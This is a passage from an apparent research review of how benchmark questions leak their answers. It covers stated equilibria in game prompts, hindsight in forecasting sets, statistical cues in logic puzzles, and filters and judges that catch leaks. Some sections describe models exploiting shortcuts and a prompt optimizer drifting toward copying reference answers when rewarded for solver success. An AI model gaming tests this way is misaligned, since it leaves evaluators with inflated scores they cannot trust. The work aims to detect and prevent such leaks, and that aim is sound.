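The experiment also covers only one game and one way of answering. The Matching Pennies prompt stated its equilibrium too, but the researchers didn't test it without the statement. In the prompts they compared, the model had to answer in one word, with no visible reasoning. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked for step-by-step reasoning, with the equilibrium sentence in place, Llama-3-70B went from cooperating in every round to defecting in almost every round. A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to use a stated equilibrium, so deleting the sentence from the step-by-step prompt would have been most informative.

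Most importantly, the question in the prompt is what the model chooses, which has no single correct answer to leak. Two copies that cooperate for 50 rounds earn 150 each, compared with 50 each if they defect. The prompt specifies only "many rounds", and when players don't know which round is the last, cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. A model may therefore understand the game and still cooperate after reading "Nash: both defect".

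Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 neutral games with random payoffs, including the six already mentioned. They used no names, stated no equilibria and labelled the actions Circle and Square. Play came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B. These models often fail to play an equilibrium they haven't been told, so in a test of ability that asked "What is the equilibrium?", stating it would probably raise their scores sharply.

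### Stories with the game theory taken out

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the underlying game's structure the model sees. The benchmark first appeared in February 2026, and the figures here come from the revised version. It contains 1,535 stories about dangerous situations involving AI, each built on one of six simple games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which accelerating development counts as defecting.

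The researchers started from a public catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1 picked 604 entries in which several parties' decisions affect each other and matched each to the games that might fit it, which gave 1,816 combinations of entry and game. For each combination, it then wrote a story from both players' points of view and a separate table of payoffs. The researchers told it not to use terms such as "payoff", "matrix" and "row player" in the stories.

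GPT-5.1 also scored each story from 0 to 10 for realism and for how clearly it matched the intended game. The researchers kept the stories that scored at least 8 on both, about 85% of them. A short program then confirmed that 1,530 of the 1,535 payoff tables had the right structure, but it did not check the stories.

For the human check, two members of the research team read 30 stories without the payoffs and sorted them into the six games. They gave the same label to 26. This is evidence that the stories convey their structure, at least to people who know the games, but the 30 stories are only 2% of the collection.

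The story also shows that the ban on terminology hides little. The defence minister says that accelerating while the rival holds back is "my best outcome" and that the reverse is "by far my worst case". The story ranks all four outcomes, so a careful reader can see that accelerating is better for the minister whatever the rival does. The filter encourages explicit rankings, because stories that leave the ranking vague score poorly on structure. The stories do leave out the numbers and the vocabulary.

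### What exposing the payoffs changed

Each model reads the story from each player's side and chooses for both players. Cobben and colleagues record how often the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium and how often it gives the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the equilibrium, but mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff.

Adding the payoff numbers to the stories raised equilibrium play by 7.7 points and lowered welfare-maximising play by 10.6 across 14 models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a related game, Chicken. In Chicken, each player does best by pressing ahead while the other gives way, but if both press ahead they crash, which is the worst result for both. The two changes differ in size because some outcomes count as neither, such as a crash in Chicken or one player cooperating while the other defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

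The effect varied between models, which the averages don't show. Welfare-maximising play fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro or Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Removing the stories had a larger effect. Given only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, models played the equilibrium 91% of the time on average. Given the stories without numbers, they chose mutual cooperation in 47% of cases, so they played the equilibrium in at most 53%. Models also differed from one another far more when given the stories. Claude 4.5 Opus chose mutual cooperation in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%, while the great majority of models defected when they saw only the numbers.

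Deleting a story exposes the game's structure, but it also removes the weapons, the patients and the public, which are reasons to care about the outcome. A model that defects in a table of numbers and cooperates in a story about autonomous weapons may have understood the game equally well both times. Adding numbers to the story is a better test of the effect of exposing the structure, because it leaves those reasons in place.

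Even that test changes more than the presentation. The stories rank the outcomes but leave out how much better one is than another, and in Chicken the outcome with the highest total depends on those amounts. Mutual restraint has the highest total in 61% of the Chicken games and ties for it in another 33%, but in the remaining 6% the total is higher when one side gives way. When Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs at random while preserving their order, the best outcome in Chicken changed in 67% of draws. A model given only the story therefore can't always tell which choice maximises the total, so for that score the question isn't fully faithful. This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every set of payoffs in the collection favours mutual cooperation by a wide margin.

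### Inflation needs a right answer

The formula p(L − s) assumes that everyone agrees what a correct answer is. In a test of behaviour, whether a leak raises or lowers the score depends on which score the tester reports. Adding payoffs to the stories raised equilibrium play by 7.7 points and lowered welfare by 10.6 with the same models. The stories without payoffs measure how a model acts when it reads about a situation, and those with payoffs measure how it acts when someone has already set the situation out as a game, so neither version gives the true score.

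If the question asked for the equilibrium, printing the payoffs would be an ordinary structural leak, because the solver would no longer have to turn the story into a game. But Cobben and colleagues want to know whether models choose harmful actions in realistic settings. The stories suit that purpose better because they resemble what a model would read in use, where people asking for advice about a rival seldom supply a payoff table.

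In four models' written reasoning on the benchmark, talk of maximising one's own payoff was 27 points more common in cases that ended badly for the group, and talk of the total benefit was 21 points more common in cases that ended well. Payoff tables may prompt models to focus on their own payoff, though this correlation can't establish that they do.

Changes that reveal nothing about the structure can have effects of the same size. In the benchmark's coordination games, the two players succeed if they pick the same option without communicating, and models did so 85% of the time when they saw the payoffs. Shuffling the options lowered this rate by 10.5 points because some models had been choosing the first option. A tester who reorders a question's options while removing a leak could mistake the resulting drop for evidence that the leak had inflated scores.

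## Questions that give the answer away without stating it

An editor can find a stated answer or a hint by reading the question that contains it, but reading questions one at a time won't reveal a leak in the set as a whole. A solver may notice that the answers follow a pattern, or realise that nobody would have included a question if its answer had been different. The score will then overstate what the solver can do, even if each question is faithful and neutrally worded.

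### Questions that exist because of their answers

Forecasting tests often leak this way. The cleanest test of a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take years, so researchers usually backtest by asking a model about past events it shouldn't know about. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how the choice of questions can then reveal the outcomes.

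Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 can use the question because the answer is known to be no. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. A solver that knows the date of the test can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. Nobody knew the answer when the question was written, so the leak came from the tester's decision to keep only questions with known answers.

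In general, the odds of "yes" for a question in the test are

(ordinary odds of "yes") × P(included | yes) / P(included | no).

For the question about the Queen, P(included | yes) is zero. Most cases are less extreme. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a question about it is 20 times as likely to be included in the test if the event happens. Given that the question was included, the odds are 20 to 9, so a solver that knows how the builder chose the questions should answer 69%.

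Questions written from news articles are especially likely to leak, because the news mostly covers things that happen. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been $0. But few articles mention a company after it closes, so a model that writes questions from articles is unlikely to produce that question. The model's revenue questions will mostly concern companies that survived, and a solver can learn to ignore the risk of closure.

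Paleka and colleagues found such leaks in several published tests. In a set that Halawi and colleagues collected, at least 3.8% of the questions concerned events that happened early, so a solver could answer them without forecasting. For example, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can have a known answer in 2024 only if the answer is yes. In a set by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial once a solver knew when they had been settled.

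They also trained DeBERTa, a language model released in 2021, to answer from the question text without any articles. On questions that Dai, Teehan and Ren had generated from news, it got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right and up to 80% of the four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. It could not have known about the events, so it must have learned patterns in the questions. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the generator with a newer model and better prompts, accuracy on four-option questions was still 55%. On questions from forecasting sites, accuracy was 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold.

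Some builders add copies of the questions, altered slightly so that the outcome is the opposite, which stops a solver from succeeding by always answering "yes". Paleka used this method in earlier work, but Paleka and colleagues call it only a partial fix because the questions remain far too specific. One is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. They estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set by Dai and colleagues are this specific, though they acknowledge that the judgment is subjective. An altered copy might name a different street, but a solver could still infer that someone had found a body nearby. It would then only have to pick the right street, not judge how likely the event was.

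Checking a question's wording doesn't help much when the question gives the answer away without stating it. For example, the leak-removal prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) looks for answers in the question text and leaves yes/no questions unchanged.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question that people wrote in advance only if the tester could by now have confirmed any possible answer. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) followed a similar rule in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* when they assembled a test of 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They kept only questions originally scheduled to close by then. This rule would exclude the questions about the Queen and Sudan but keep the one about Omira Street, because a tester could have confirmed either answer to it by December 2024.

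Paleka and colleagues have no proof that these leaks raised any published score. They also note that trivial questions may not change rankings, since every solver gets them, although some solvers may exploit them more than others.

### Writing the questions first

A builder can avoid hindsight by writing the questions before the events. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 about events due by the end of that year. They collected the answers in January 2026. The answer was yes for 29.1% of the questions, so always answering no would have been right about 71% of the time. Questions about whether a plan announced by a large institution would happen within three months almost always had the answer no.

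This pattern is a statistical cue, but not clearly a fault, because large institutions are slow and a good forecaster should know that. It also explains only part of the scores. Bosse and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Forecasting 29% every time would score about 0.207, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134.

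In a simulated world, researchers can measure how much a solver gains from knowing how questions were selected. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, ran a city-building game from a saved position 1,000 times with different random seeds, and took the share of runs in which an event occurred as its true probability. To test forecasts of rare events, they selected 940 questions with probabilities above zero and no higher than 5%. None of the 24 models tested, all given a detailed report on the city, did better than answering 5% every time. That constant answer relies on knowing how the questions were chosen. Sixteen of the models beat a base rate calculated from other cities without that knowledge. A solver that had learned the selection rule could therefore outscore all 24 models on these questions without reading the reports.

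### Counting the rules

In logic puzzles, the mathematics itself can create a cue. Suppose that in every puzzle Alice is tall, and the question is whether it follows that she is kind. Each rule links two of the traits tall, calm and kind, as in "If Alice is tall, she is calm." There are six possible rules, and the generator picks some of them at random. It follows that Alice is kind if the puzzle includes either the rule from tall to kind or both the rule from tall to calm and the rule from calm to kind.

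| Rules in the puzzle | Possible puzzles | Puzzles where "kind" follows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

An extra rule can never undo a proof, so statements tend to be provable more often in puzzles with more rules. If each number of rules is equally common, a solver can say "yes" whenever there are three or more rules and be right 79% of the time without reading any of them.

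*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports this cue in larger puzzles of the same kind, with up to 30 traits and 120 rules. In one collection, the statement was provable in 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

They trained BERT, an early language model, on puzzles generated in two ways. One method draws the facts and rules at random and then computes the answer. The other assigns the answers first and then adds rules that agree with them, much as Ren and colleagues' linear-program generator starts from a solution. The table shows BERT's accuracy on puzzles that take six reasoning steps.

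| Training puzzles | Tested on rules-first puzzles | Tested on answers-first puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | 69.2% | 99.0% |

The correct way to solve a puzzle is the same whichever method produced it, so BERT had not learned to reason correctly. Training on both kinds of puzzle didn't fix this. BERT then scored 95.6% on a mixture of the two, but 55.2% on a slightly altered version of the answers-first puzzles. Zhang and colleagues also showed that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand, after which it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

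To check whether BERT was counting rules, the researchers balanced the rules-first collection so that, for each number of rules up to 80, about half the statements were provable. The BERT model trained on the original collection scored 88.3% on balanced six-step puzzles, down from 95.5%. Training on the balanced collection instead raised the score on the answers-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%. BERT had therefore used the number of rules, but most of its failure on the answers-first puzzles must have had other causes.

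### Why builders can't remove every cue

Balancing a collection means throwing puzzles away. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature are provable, only 1 − p are not, so a half-and-half set can keep at most a fraction 2(1 − p) of the puzzles. With 80 rules, balancing cut 2,322 puzzles to 339. To keep the set at its original size, the builder has to generate at least 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles.

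Combining features makes this worse because together they predict the answer more reliably. Zhang and colleagues give these figures:

| Feature of the puzzle | Share provable | Puzzles needed, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| The same, with an average length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 |
| The same, with 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

The average length is the number of traits per rule, counting each fact as a rule of length one. These multiples are minimums, since each row balances only one combination of values and other combinations may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues at once is computationally infeasible, and that some may be too complex to identify.

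Instead of discarding puzzles, a builder could pair each provable puzzle with an unprovable one that has the same numbers of facts and rules and the same rule lengths. This would remove all three cues without a 55-fold increase. It would not remove cues the builder hadn't thought of, so the argument that some will remain still holds.

BERT's failure is weak evidence of what current models can learn. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), Hazra, Venturato and colleagues tested newer models on randomly generated satisfiability problems. Accuracy fell significantly on harder problems, where they argue statistical shortcuts are unavailable, but DeepSeek R1 showed signs of having learned the underlying reasoning.

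### Hiding part of the question

A builder can look for cues by removing information the solver needs. In the bakery problem, the builder might delete the prices and limits, or show only a list of possible answers. A solver that still beats chance must be getting the answer without solving the problem.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of rooms. Most of them come from templates filled in with object counts, positions and room sizes, so a program can compute the answers. Given the questions and any answer options but no video, the language model Qwen2-7B scored 24.7 out of 100. The researchers then trained it on four-fifths of the questions with their answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every question. The score rose to 42.7,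 still without any video.

Some of the cues are simple. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", and objects such as dishwashers vary so little in size that a solver can estimate their size from the name alone. A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test questions. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made mostly from the same templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it.

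They also used handwritten filters to remove the 54% of questions that seemed easiest to guess. The trained video model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap grew from 12.4 points to 16.7, while removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged. But training still raised the score without video by 11.7 points on the filtered set, so the filters left many cues in place.

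*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trained a small model to choose from the answer options without seeing the questions. The model scored 39% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test drawn from human exams, where guessing gives 25%. On a version in which a language model had written all the questions and options, it scored 61%. On MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo had added wrong options to bring the total to ten, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing.

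### What a partial question can't reveal

A high score on partial input shows that a shortcut exists, but not how much it inflates scores, because a model may not use the shortcut when it can see the whole question, as Chandak and colleagues note. Their trained model is also better at finding cues than an ordinary solver. It scored 41% when given only the MMLU-Pro options, while the same model without training scored 23%.

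Some success on partial input comes from prior knowledge rather than cues in the test. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a test of university-level subjects, without seeing the images. But when Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on that test's text, its score barely changed, from 34.2 to 33.6. They conclude that GPT-4o's score came mostly from prior knowledge.

A model may also infer the question from the options and then answer it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines the written reasoning of models that saw only the options, and finds some simple shortcuts but also less problematic strategies. The distinction affects which questions a benchmark builder should remove. In *BenchMarker* (2026), models did much better on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on questions where an automated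 check had found a shortcut.

A score at chance doesn't rule out a leak either, because a stronger model might find a cue that the first one missed. The shortcut may also depend on the hidden part. For example, Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) warn in *EpiQAL*, a test of epidemiology, that a model can pick the right option because that option shares words with the question, so hiding the question would also hide the cue.

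The same goes for the cue in Ren and colleagues' linear programs, where the best solution always uses up every limit. A solver needs the numbers to exploit this cue, so if a tester deletes them, the solver will fail and the test will seem free of cues.

Changing how the generator samples problems, as Zhang and colleagues did, would expose this cue. If walnut cakes earned $1 instead of $3, the best plan would be four plain cakes, which earn $8 and leave the walnuts unused. A solver that compares the corners would still find this plan, but one that assumes every limit is used up would choose two of each and answer $6.

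## Whether instructions, filters and withheld answers prevent leaks

A builder can tell the writer not to leak, search the finished text for leaks, or keep the answer from the writer. Instructions alone often fail. Filters catch most stated answers but few hints about method. Withholding the answer makes stated answers rare but doesn't stop the hints.

### Telling the writer not to leak

The largest test of instructions comes from OpenForesight, a set of forecasting questions for training language models, described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions for each of 248,321 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. Each question came with a short background, rules for settling it, and an answer copied from the article, usually one to three words long. One question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister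 by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, discarded questions that the article didn't clearly settle and chose the best remaining question for each article. The builders had explicitly told the writer not to reveal answers, but over 40% of the chosen questions contained the exact answer text. This was an easy mistake to make because the writer had just copied the answer from the same article it had to use for the background and rules.

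Llama-4-Maverick then looked for anything in the question, background or rules that revealed the answer, and replaced it with generic words. This fixed about 90% of the questions that contained the answer text. The builders found the rest with an exact text search and discarded them.

| After this step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Writing three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Discarding invalid questions | 295,274 |
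| Choosing the best question per article | 157,260 |
| Rewriting or discarding leaks | 150,500 |
| Discarding numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Discarding questions settled before 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 60,000 of the 157,260 chosen questions contained the answer. The builders dropped only 6,760 questions when they removed leaks, so they kept most of the leaking ones by rewriting them.

Richter and colleagues gave their writer stricter instructions: to write as if it had never seen the reference answer, and not to hint at the answer or narrow the range of solutions. Their filters still rejected 3% to 18% of its prompts, depending on the task. These rates are not comparable with OpenForesight's 40%, because the filters check only for heavy copying and a list of telltale phrases.

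Using a stronger model to write the questions may help, since it may follow instructions better. The OpenForesight team used o4-mini-high for a smaller set of validation questions and found that it followed the guidelines better, at about ten times the cost, but they give no separate leak rate for it.

### Training on leaking questions

The OpenForesight team also tested how leaks affect a model trained on them. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on three sets of questions with the same settings. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions without leaks improved it. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more, although those questions also came from a single outlet, Forbes.

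The team suggests that the first model may have learned shortcuts. If copying a name from the background earns a reward, training does little to teach forecasting, and copying fails when the name isn't there. The result is good evidence that models learn to use stated answers during training. It doesn't show how much leaks inflate a test score, because the leaks were in the training questions, not the test.

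### Searching for the answer text

An exact search catches every copy of the answer but misses descriptions of it. If the background to the Ukrainian question described the economy minister as the favourite, the search would find nothing, although Svyrydenko held that post at the time. Rewriting the text to remove the name can create such leaks, because the model is given the name and may replace it with a description that fits only one person.

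Exact searches also flag harmless text. One of the team's validation questions asks which of three golfers, Rory McIlroy, Scottie Scheffler or Viktor Hovland, will have the lowest first-round score at the 2025 Scottish Open. The answer is Hovland. The question has to name him, but this does not reveal the answer because it names the other two as well. The published rule would still discard the question. Applied strictly, the rule also creates a statistical cue, because a solver could learn that the answer is never named in the question.

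Two of the five examples the team prints from the finished dataset appear to leak their answers. One asks for the recipient of the Lesotho–Botswana water transfer scheme, and the answer is Botswana. The other asks which African country will host the G20 summit in November 2025, and its background says South Africa holds the G20 presidency. The team shortened these questions for printing, so the full versions may not contain the answers. But replacing "South Africa" with "the country that holds the presidency" would hardly help, since that country normally hosts the summit.

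Short answers cause another kind of false alarm. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 2, almost any text about the problem will contain that number. OpenForesight avoids this by dropping numerical answers, but most tests built from formal problems can't do that.

### Overlap scores and telltale phrases

When the reference answer is a program or a worked solution, a writer will rarely copy all of it, so Richter and colleagues filter prompts with their measure of shared character sequences. They use sequences of six characters and reject a prompt that scores above a limit between 0.25 and 0.45, depending on the task. They set the limits so that almost all complete, well-specified prompts would pass. The writer gets up to eight attempts, and if all eight fail, the solver receives the user's original request.

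This score can miss the most damaging leak, which is the final answer itself. Suppose a worked solution is 600 characters long and ends with "The final answer is 42". It contains up to 595 six-character sequences, and only 17 of them are in that last sentence. A prompt that copies only this sentence scores about 0.03, far below any of the limits.

Richter and colleagues added a list of phrases to catch such cases, including "The correct answer is" and "The best option is". This raised the share of rejected prompts from 6.7% to 18.0% on medical questions, so most of the rejected medical prompts had passed the overlap test. The share rose from 10.0% to 16.7% on multiple-choice mathematics. It stayed at 3.1% on programming tasks, probably because programs don't end with a sentence that states the answer.

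Neither method detects a prompt that narrows down the answer without copying it. Suppose a user asks why a function crashes, and the reference answer is that it can't handle an empty list. A writer who rephrases the request as "What should this function do with an empty list?" reveals the cause of the crash.

Some copying is also necessary. One programming task is to write a function that checks whether a string represents an integer. To pass the hidden tests, the function must return `None` for an empty string, a quirk of the reference program that the task description doesn't mention. GPT-4.1-mini failed this task every time. A faithful question has to include the quirk, even though this reveals part of the program. Richter and colleagues found that another model could reconstruct the reference programs more closely from their improved prompts than from the original descriptions, which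 they attribute to such details. A very strict limit on overlap would therefore remove requirements as well as leaks.

### Asking a model to judge

A language model can recognise a reworded answer that a text search would miss. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* gives the clearest measurement of how well this works. In that study, GPT-OSS-120B writes questions that help a model extract facts from medical documents. It writes them with access to the correct facts, then revises them for up to five rounds based on how many facts they help extract. It also checks for leaks in each round.

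Before this check, 42% to 55% of rounds, depending on the dataset, produced at least one question containing a correct fact word for word, even though the instructions for revising questions prohibited it. The researchers then read 600 checked sets of questions and found five with leaks the model missed.

The reported false-negative rate of 0.83% is slightly too favourable because it counts all 600 sets, many of which never contained a leak. If the sets leaked at the usual rate, about 280 contained a leak, and the judge missed 1.8% of those. That is still a good result, and it makes a model judge the best-supported filter for stated answers.

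However, the judge's instructions allow hints. The judge must reject "Is the patient's hemoglobin 7.2 g/dL?" when that measurement is one of the facts to extract, but it must accept "What hematological abnormalities were identified?" The second question still implies that the document mentions problems with the patient's blood. In the researchers' main example, a patient has four reactions to the drug paroxetine. A single general question retrieves two of them, while four questions, each about a different category of symptom, retrieve all four. From those four questions, the solver can infer where to look and that there is something to find.

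The scores suggest such hints could matter. The researchers use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses facts or adds wrong ones.

| Who wrote the questions | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, without seeing the facts | 46.1 |
| Human experts | 61.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, seeing the facts, after checks and revision | 80.3 |

The researchers then trained smaller models on the best questions and had them write new ones without seeing the facts. On a separate set of documents, the new questions scored 62.7, compared with 61.3 for the experts' questions. The advantage over experts fell from 18.6 points with the facts visible to 1.4 with them hidden, although the writers and documents also changed.

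Some of the lost advantage may have been legitimate, since a writer who knows what a document contains can ask more precise questions. The researchers argue against hidden leaks by noting that the trained writers also did well on unfamiliar documents. This is a good defence of the trained writers, which had no facts to leak, but it doesn't show that the 80.3 result was free of hints.

### Help that stops short of the answer

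*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a solver can gain from text that doesn't state the answer and so would pass a filter that searches for it. The researchers had stronger models write out their reasoning on AIME problems, then revealed it to four weaker models a tenth at a time. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the text included the answer. When they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88% came before the text included it.

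The weaker models could solve between 16% and 46% of the problems alone, so some of these early successes probably did not depend on the borrowed reasoning. The borrowed text was also far longer than a stray hint in a test question. Even so, the result shows that text can pass an answer filter and still contain much of the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

Logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a table, such as who lives in which house and what they drink, show the same thing more precisely. When models could continue reasoning, they first reached the full solution after seeing an average of only 38% of its entries. A filter that looks for the complete answer would have passed most of the texts they saw. For such problems, the builder has to search for each part of the answer separately.

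### Rewarding the writer for the solver's success

Leaks become more likely when a builder improves the model that writes the prompts by measuring how often the solver succeeds, because copying the answer into the prompt is the surest way to raise the solver's score. Richter and colleagues automated this process. One model wrote prompts according to a set of guidelines, another tried to solve them, and an optimizer revised the guidelines to raise the solver's score.

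Without a limit on overlap, the prompts became more like the reference answers. The optimizer was not instructed to leak answers, but it kept whatever worked. One set of guidelines for programming tasks told the writer to take loop bounds, comparison operators and starting values from the reference program. These details help reproduce that particular program but are not requirements that every correct program must meet.

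The overlap limit reduced the copying and made the answers harder for another model to reconstruct. But Richter and colleagues found that the optimizer still overvalued guidelines whose prompts happened to leak in ways the filter missed.

Their results on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, show that such scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini solved 49.9% of the tasks with the original descriptions, 72.6% when the writer followed guidelines from human experts, and 91.8% with the optimized guidelines. Richter and colleagues conclude that the original descriptions left out important requirements, which is plausible given cases like the empty string. But the writer could see the reference programs, so some of the 42-point gain could equally come from hints about how to write the program. The scores alone can't separate the two effects.

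Test builders apply a milder form of this pressure when they discard questions that no model can answer. The OpenForesight team kept a test question only if Grok 4.1 Fast could answer it with a search tool, which removed 15% of the candidates. This is a sensible way to find broken questions, but questions that leak their answers are more likely to pass the filter.

### Keeping the answer from the writer

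A model that phrases questions can't copy the answers into them if it never receives the answers. In GroundEval, an agent has to search an organisation's records to answer questions about what happened there, such as whether anyone wrote a review after a particular incident. Flynt gives the model that phrases these questions only surface details, such as a person, a date, a type of event and a style of phrasing.

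A program then rejects any question that contains the answer, the identifier of a relevant document or a loaded phrase. It also rejects circular questions, such as whether a report that was late because of a repair would have arrived sooner if the repair had happened sooner. After repeated rejections, it uses a fixed, neutrally worded template.

Withholding the answer doesn't prevent patterns across the whole set of questions, so Flynt controls these separately. The generator limits how many questions concern the same person or type of event. It also balances the possible answers, so some questions about missing documents concern documents that exist. Flynt's description of these controls doesn't include a measurement of how many leaks they prevent.

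In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in a more demanding case, where the writer had an incentive to leak. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write up to ten hints for a mathematics problem, and rewarded it when the hints helped a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, solve the problem. They never showed the small model the answer, and they instructed it not to solve the problem.

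A judge that did see the answers flagged only 0.44% of the hints as stating the answer, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint. Labiad and colleagues don't report checking the judge's decisions by hand, but the rate is far below the rates for writers that could see the answer.

The hints still helped a great deal. The test used 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed in all of 128 earlier attempts. Given another 128 attempts, it solved this share of them at least once:

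| What the larger model received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 19.0% |
| General advice, such as "work backwards" | 22.6% |
| Hints written for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Hints from the small model before training | 28.9% |
| Hints from the small model after training | 39.2% |

Stated answers could explain at most 3 of the 20 points gained, even if every flagged problem was solved only because of one. The rest came mostly from advice about how to solve the particular problem. The system was meant to give such advice, but in a test question it would be a structural leak. The advice raised success on a single attempt by much less in absolute terms, from 0.23% to 2.18%, because these problems were so hard for the solver.

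The difficulty of the problems probably also helped keep the leak rate low. When Labiad and colleagues trained the same small model to answer the problems directly, it got about 16% right on a single attempt, so it could not have produced most of the answers itself. A writer that can solve a problem can leak the answer even when the answer is withheld. Current models can easily solve problems as small as the bakery one, so withholding the answer is a weaker protection with them.

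### What the writer has to know

GroundEval can give its writer very little information because the solver finds the evidence elsewhere. Most questions built from formal problems have to contain everything the solver needs, so the writer has to know it too. A writer needs to know a linear program's limits and prices to turn it into a story, and the writer of a Prisoner's Dilemma story needs to know how each player ranks the outcomes.

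The builder can still withhold the answer, the best plan, the name of the problem type and any program that solves the problem. The builder can also replace the formula with a list of plain facts, such as what each item costs and how much time is available. This removes some of the vocabulary that the writer might repeat, but a capable model will often recognise the problem anyway.

The builder therefore needs to check for structural leaks after the text is written. A judge could compare the text with the list of facts and flag any sentence that goes beyond them and helps the solver. The judges in the information-extraction study and in the work of Labiad and colleagues looked only for stated answers, so their low miss rates and leak rates don't show how well a judge would detect structural leaks.

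### A combined procedure

These safeguards work best in a particular order. The steps below come from separate studies, none of which tested the whole sequence.

Suppose the specification is

maximize 100a + 70b + 50c
subject to 5a + 4b + 3c ≤ 7, where a, b and c are each 0 or 1.

A program tries all eight combinations and finds that the best is b = c = 1, which gives 120.

When the answer is withheld, the writer receives the three times, the three prices, the seven-hour limit and the rule that each job must be done in full or not at all. It doesn't receive the 120, the best combination or the term "knapsack problem".

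**Write.** The instructions ask for a story that states each fact once and doesn't comment on what to choose. The result might be:

> Mira has seven hours to repair donated items for a charity sale. The clock needs five hours and would sell for $100. The lamp needs four hours and would sell for $70, and the radio needs three hours and would sell for $50. She can't sell anything that is only partly repaired. What is the most her repairs can raise?

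**Filter.** A text search and a judge, both with access to the answer, examine the story. They would treat some possible additions differently:

| Added sentence | Search for "120" | Judge looking for stated answers |
|---|---|---|
| "She hopes to raise $120." | Catches it | Should catch it |
| "She hopes to raise ten dozen dollars." | Misses it | Should catch it |
| "The clock will have to wait until next year." | Misses it | May miss it |
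| "The most valuable repair isn't always the best choice." | Misses it | Will probably miss it |

The third sentence leaves only the lamp and the radio, which together take exactly seven hours. The fourth is a warning against starting with the clock, the obvious mistake. A second judge, which compares the story with the list of facts, should catch both leaks. If any check fails, the writer should produce a new draft without being told why, because an editor given the answer could put it back in another form. After several failures, the builder can use a fixed template, as Flynt does.

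The **faithfulness check** has to follow the filter, which may have removed something the solver needs. For example, an overcautious judge might object to the sentence about partly repaired items. Without that sentence, a reader could assume that Mira can earn half the lamp's price for half the work, which would make the best total $135. A round-trip translation by a model that hasn't seen the specification would expose the change.

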